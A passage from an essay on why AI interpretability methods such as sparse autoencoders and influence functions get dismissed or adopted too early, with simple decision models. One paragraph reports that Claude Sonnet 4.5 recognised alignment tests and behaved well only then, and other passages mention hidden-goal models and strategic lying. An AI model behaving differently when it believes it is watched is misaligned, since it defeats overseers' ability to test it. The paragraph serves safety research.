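Some negative results cover many versions of a method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets and tried eight designs, but only for one purpose, detecting concepts that somebody had already named. Researchers probably vary the purpose least, because they have to fix a task before they can compare scores on a benchmark.

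A negative result also applies to more cases when researchers know why the method failed. Google's averaging probe missed short attacks in long prompts because averaging diluted them. Any probe that averages in the same way would have this problem, and knowing the cause suggests a fix. Smith and colleagues had no such explanation for why sparse autoencoders failed to match probes. They wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they avoided confident statements about which flaws future versions would have.

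Positive results are just as narrow. The Golden Gate demonstration showed that turning up one latent could change what one model talked about, but not that this worked better than asking the model to talk about the bridge. AxBench later made that comparison.

### From cautious posts to a change of mood

Basu and colleagues called for better estimators of influence, but a few years later a university course page described influence functions as ineffective for neural networks. With debate, by contrast, the 2022 researchers themselves moved from a careful conclusion to a broad one, while others in the field kept running experiments.

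Sparse autoencoders have the best-documented shift in opinion. The DeepMind post that did most to turn opinion against them was heavily qualified. Smith and colleagues wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. The overall lack of successes worried them, because if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks on which they beat simple baselines should not be so hard to find. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method and described what might bring the team back to it, such as real progress on its main flaws.

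In one place, the team went beyond the experiments in the post. They predicted that related techniques such as transcoders, which imitate a part of the network instead of rewriting its activations, were also unlikely to transform the field soon and "plausibly never will". None of the experiments involved transcoders, and the team labelled the claim as a forecast.

Many people took a simpler message from the DeepMind post, that sparse autoencoders don't work. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso reports that people now tell him this, implying that he should work on something else. He calls this "an overcorrection" and identifies the post as the turning point. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the method's value, since he admits it did not help his own research at all. But he is describing conversations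 and doesn't say how many he had.

Potts gives a similar but more detailed account in his 2026 annotations. He says people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as the same thing for only ten months, from May 2024 to March 2025. During that time he often met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. He says negative evaluations made little difference until influential people inside the movement began to express doubts, and then opinion changed almost at once.

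This account needs some correction, because outside evaluations did influence at least one group of insiders. Among their reasons for changing course, Smith and colleagues cited outside studies, including AxBench, which Potts had helped build. AxBench had been out for only about two months when the DeepMind post appeared. Opinion may have turned quickly partly because much of the evidence arrived within a few months.

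A sudden turn doesn't require anyone to be irrational, however. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains why with the example of a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you all announced red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your marbles, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so you should announce red too.

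The second and third people may also have ignored their own marbles, so their announcements may add little evidence, but everyone after you will follow along. Similarly, a researcher who hears from ten colleagues that sparse autoencoders don't work may be hearing about one blog post ten times. The enthusiasm of 2024 could have spread this way too. Laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this situation, though nobody has measured how much of the change of mood about sparse autoencoders happened this way.

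### Judging methods by useful tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change of direction. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now wanted to judge every method by "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that should indicate whether a method will help with a more important problem in future models.

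In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, said he had learned little from the first half of 2024. The team had spent those months improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing whether better reconstruction made them more useful. It learned much more once it asked what people could do with the autoencoders. The answer matched the distinction Peng and colleagues had drawn between known and unknown concepts, and Nanda called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for the unknown ones.

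In Nanda's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one describing a test and one describing a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best method used a single pair of prompts and did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

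Testing a method on useful tasks helps prevent both premature enthusiasm and premature dismissal, which is a good reason to do it. Such tasks would probably have restrained the enthusiasm of 2024. The team also learned from them what sparse autoencoders were good for, which it could not have learned from a poor reconstruction score.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises judging these tools by a chosen downstream measure.

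Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it. The DeepMind team also warned that people can overfit to a task. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie.

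The remaining part of the objection is that researchers can only choose tasks they can measure now. Failure on such tasks is a good reason to say that a method isn't useful yet, but a much weaker reason to say that it never will be.

The team was again more cautious than some of its readers. It described ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and said it was not calling that work useless. Yet Potts reports that the post made many people around him more sceptical of interpretability research as a whole. He also thinks four years was a short trial for a goal that might take forty years.

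The second statement therefore describes what happened to influence functions and sparse autoencoders, although much of the evidence about sparse autoencoders is personal impressions. It is hard to say from so few cases whether this happens "often", especially since the field never really dismissed debate as a method.

### Why a wrong dismissal can last

A small calculation shows how a fair procedure can correct one kind of mistake and not the other. Suppose that a sound method beats its baseline on 60% of tasks and an unsound one on 40%. Researchers try each method on three tasks and drop it if it fails at least two. The chance that they drop a sound method is

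3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

or about 35%. An unsound method has exactly the same chance of succeeding at least twice and being adopted, so the procedure treats the two alike at this stage.

Researchers then keep using the methods they adopted. If they require at least 11 successes in 20 further trials, only about 13% of the unsound methods they adopted survive. Across both stages, they keep fewer than 5% of all unsound methods. But the 35% of sound methods that they dropped get no further trials, so they all stay dropped. If researchers gave those methods the same 20 trials, about three-quarters would pass and return.

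In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they really are, especially new and risky ones. This bias is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

The example assumes that researchers abandon a method completely, which rarely happens. People kept working on influence functions and sparse autoencoders after opinion turned against them. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if people keep testing a disappointing option but do so less often.

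Suppose a method is neither better nor worse than its baseline, so its true average advantage is 0. Individual trials vary around this with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers run two trials, then ten more if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two trials average +1, the ten later ones bring the expected final average down to 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single later trial brings it up only to −0.67.

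Good luck gets washed out and bad luck mostly stays. With *k* trials at first, then *h* more after a good start or *l* more after a bad one, the expected error is

−σ√*k*(*h* − *l*) / [√(2π)(*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)],

where σ is the standard deviation. Here it comes to −0.14, and about 59% of researchers following this rule would end up underrating the method. All of them would have averaged their results correctly.

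Researchers who use Bayes' theorem and allow for the number of trials avoid the bias on average. Denrell shows that more than half of them still end up with too low an opinion of a method, balanced by a minority whose opinion is well above the average. The bias shrinks with more trials, so it matters most for methods tested only a few times.

### When a whole group gives up

Zollman studied the same problem in groups of scientists, in models he published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simpler model in detail. Each scientist chooses between a familiar method that succeeds half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Everyone uses the method they currently think is better and shares the results with their contacts.

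Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time, but scientists know only that the rate is either 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three scientists think the new method is probably better, and give the 60% rate probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Each tries it ten times, and they get 4, 4 and 6 successes.

If the three scientists share all their results, each sees 14 successes and 16 failures. This divides each one's odds that the new method is better by 1.5², or 2.25, and their probabilities fall to about 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. All three now prefer the familiar method and stop testing the new one, so they get no further results that could correct the mistake. A result this bad or worse would occur about one time in ten. If the third scientist had seen only her own six successes, her probability would have risen to about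 0.81. She would have kept testing and might later have persuaded the others.

In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared less information took longer to agree but reached the right answer more often. In his 2010 version, stubborn initial opinions could also keep a good option under consideration. Disagreement helped when it was temporary, but combining stubbornness with poor communication could prevent the group from agreeing at all.

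Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with other settings and found that limited communication helped only when learning was especially hard. The groups had to be small, each scientist had to collect little data at a time, and the two options had to have nearly equal success rates, like the 50% and 50.1% Zollman had used. Otherwise, sharing less only slowed everyone down. Zollman now agrees that a variety of approaches matters little for easy problems, but he still thinks that for hard ones it prevents "premature abandonment", though it also slows consensus.

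Some comparisons in this field are close and noisy enough for the model to apply, such as comparing influence functions with a single retraining. It doesn't apply to others, such as AxBench, where prompting beat sparse autoencoders by too wide a margin for a few unlucky results to explain.

The models also omit an incentive that may lead AI researchers to correct wrong dismissals fairly quickly. A scientist in Zollman's model gains nothing by testing an option that looks worse, whereas a real researcher can publish a paper showing that a well-known negative result was mistaken. Bae and colleagues answered the fragility paper within about two years, and two published defences of sparse autoencoders followed AxBench within about eighteen months, whereas the dismissal of the bacterial theory of ulcers went uncorrected for three decades.

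Linear probes were protected in a different way. Researchers who proposed new ways of detecting a concept kept running probes for comparison, even when few people were excited about them. Denrell and March warn that guarding against the hot stove effect usually has a serious drawback, because it also makes people persist with options that really are poor. Keeping an old method as a baseline is an exception because it takes little effort, at least when the method is as easy to run as a probe.

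The third statement is therefore plausible, but nobody has counted how often AI researchers correct each kind of error. The mechanism is probably strongest for expensive methods, which outsiders can't easily retest.

### The methods that never came back

This report covers influence functions and probes because they came back into use. People remember methods like these and forget the ones that were dismissed for good and deserved to be. Potts encourages discouraged colleagues by listing fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. Many more fields surely stayed obscure, but he could not have used them as encouragement.

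The trial example shows how much this matters. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 proposed methods are sound. With the same tests as before, the expected results (rounded) are:

| Outcome | Sound methods | Unsound methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped after three trials | 35 | 583 |
| Adopted, then dropped after 20 more trials | 16 | 276 |
| Adopted and kept | 49 | 40 |

In this example, about 6% of the methods that researchers drop after three trials are sound, while 45% of those they keep after all 23 trials are unsound. Researchers are therefore wrong far more often when they keep a method than when they drop one, although they never correct any of the early dismissals. If half of all methods were sound, early dismissals and early adoptions would be wrong equally often.

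Nobody knows what proportion of dismissed methods are later rehabilitated. To estimate it, someone would have to list the methods researchers criticised in some past year, including those nobody mentions any more, and find out what became of each.

A dismissal is premature when it rests on too little evidence, even if it turns out to be right. Dismissals are usually right, so a dismissed method is unlikely to be a good one that the field overlooked. But people who dropped a method after three trials had as little evidence as people who adopted one after three trials.

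### When "it needs more work" becomes an excuse

Many dismissed methods return in a different form, as influence functions did for large language models and probes did for Gemini. Such a return is evidence against the prediction that nobody could improve the method, but the criticism of the older version may still be correct.

Anyone defending a failed method can therefore always say that the next version will work. Garriga-Alonso comes close to this. He says that sparse autoencoders "kind of work now" and show promise of working quite well in future, and that they may start working once there is a better theory of how networks represent concepts. He also makes specific proposals, such as using the model's own attention to earlier words to choose the latents, or continually adding latents and discarding the ones that don't help, but he names no result that would change his mind.

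Smith and colleagues recommend continuing in a more disciplined way, by working out the cause of a known flaw, changing the method to remove it and then checking that the flaw has gone. Success is informative because the attempt could have failed. Their example is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. A latent for words beginning with S might not respond to "snake" if another latent already represents snakes. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder made substantial progress on this problem with a fairly small change to the training loss.

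A limit set in advance also helps. For projects driven by curiosity, Google DeepMind aims to explore for two weeks, then look for an objective task that confirms the findings, and move on if there is none. Two weeks is far too short to judge an ambitious theory, and the team itself calls the limit aggressive. But setting any limit requires someone to decide beforehand how much failure is enough to stop. The rule of 11 successes in 20 trials would be useless if a method's supporters could ask for another 20 whenever it fell short.

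### Deserving research and deserving trust

Adopting a faulty safety method may do much more harm than dismissing a sound one. A company that trusts a faulty deception detector could release a dangerous model, while a company that neglects a sound one loses a safeguard but may have others. This is a good reason to be stricter about adopting a safety method than about dropping it.

Let *p* be the probability that a method is sound. Suppose that trusting a faulty method costs *F*, and neglecting a sound one costs *N*. Trusting the method has the lower expected cost only if

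*p* > *F*/(*F* + *N*).

If *F* is nine times *N*, the method needs to be more than 90% likely to be sound. Only 55% of the surviving methods in the table are sound, so none of them reaches that threshold on this evidence alone.

The threshold for studying a method is lower than the threshold for trusting it. Suppose a study takes 1 unit of resources and would show for certain whether a method is sound, and a sound method is worth 20 units. The study is worth doing if the method has more than a 5% chance of being sound. A method with a 20% chance would therefore deserve study, though it would be far from deserving trust.

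In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that people who accept a theory think the evidence entitles them to treat it as true, while people who pursue it think only that it is worth developing and testing. Scientists may reasonably pursue an idea because of an analogy or a hunch, which would be a poor reason to accept it. They can also pursue several rival ideas at once.

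Duerr and Fischer add that whether to pursue an idea depends on the resources the work would take and how much people would learn, not just on whether the idea meets a lower standard of proof than acceptance requires. Physicists, for example, expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it found the Higgs boson. On a smaller scale, comparing influence functions with the average of many retrained networks would settle something that the 2020 tests could not, whatever the result, though it might take too much computation for a large network.

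They also distinguish between whether an idea is worth pursuing at all and whether it is worth pursuing more than the alternatives. DeepMind made the second kind of judgement about sparse autoencoders, that the method did not justify as much effort as the field was giving it. Concluding from this that sparse autoencoders don't work confuses a judgement about how to divide researchers' time with a judgement about the method. This confusion may be how a heavily qualified post contributed to a change of mood that ignored its qualifications.

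Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake to people who dismiss a method too early. In 2023, people had good reasons to study sparse autoencoders, but those reasons led them to become confident that the method revealed how models think. In both cases, people assumed that whether a method is worth studying and whether it can be trusted have the same answer.

The distinction also limits what retesting can achieve. Running another 20 trials on each of the 618 methods dropped after three trials would bring back about 27 sound methods and about 74 unsound ones. That might be worthwhile if trials are cheap, but it would be a terrible way to choose a safety system, since nearly three-quarters of the methods that passed would be unsound.

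Potts distinguishes between relying on a method now and investing in its future. If his livelihood depended on assessing the risk from a particular model, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would not rely on interpretability, which he thinks has yet to produce a clear success in safety. He would still make a serious long-term investment in it, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.
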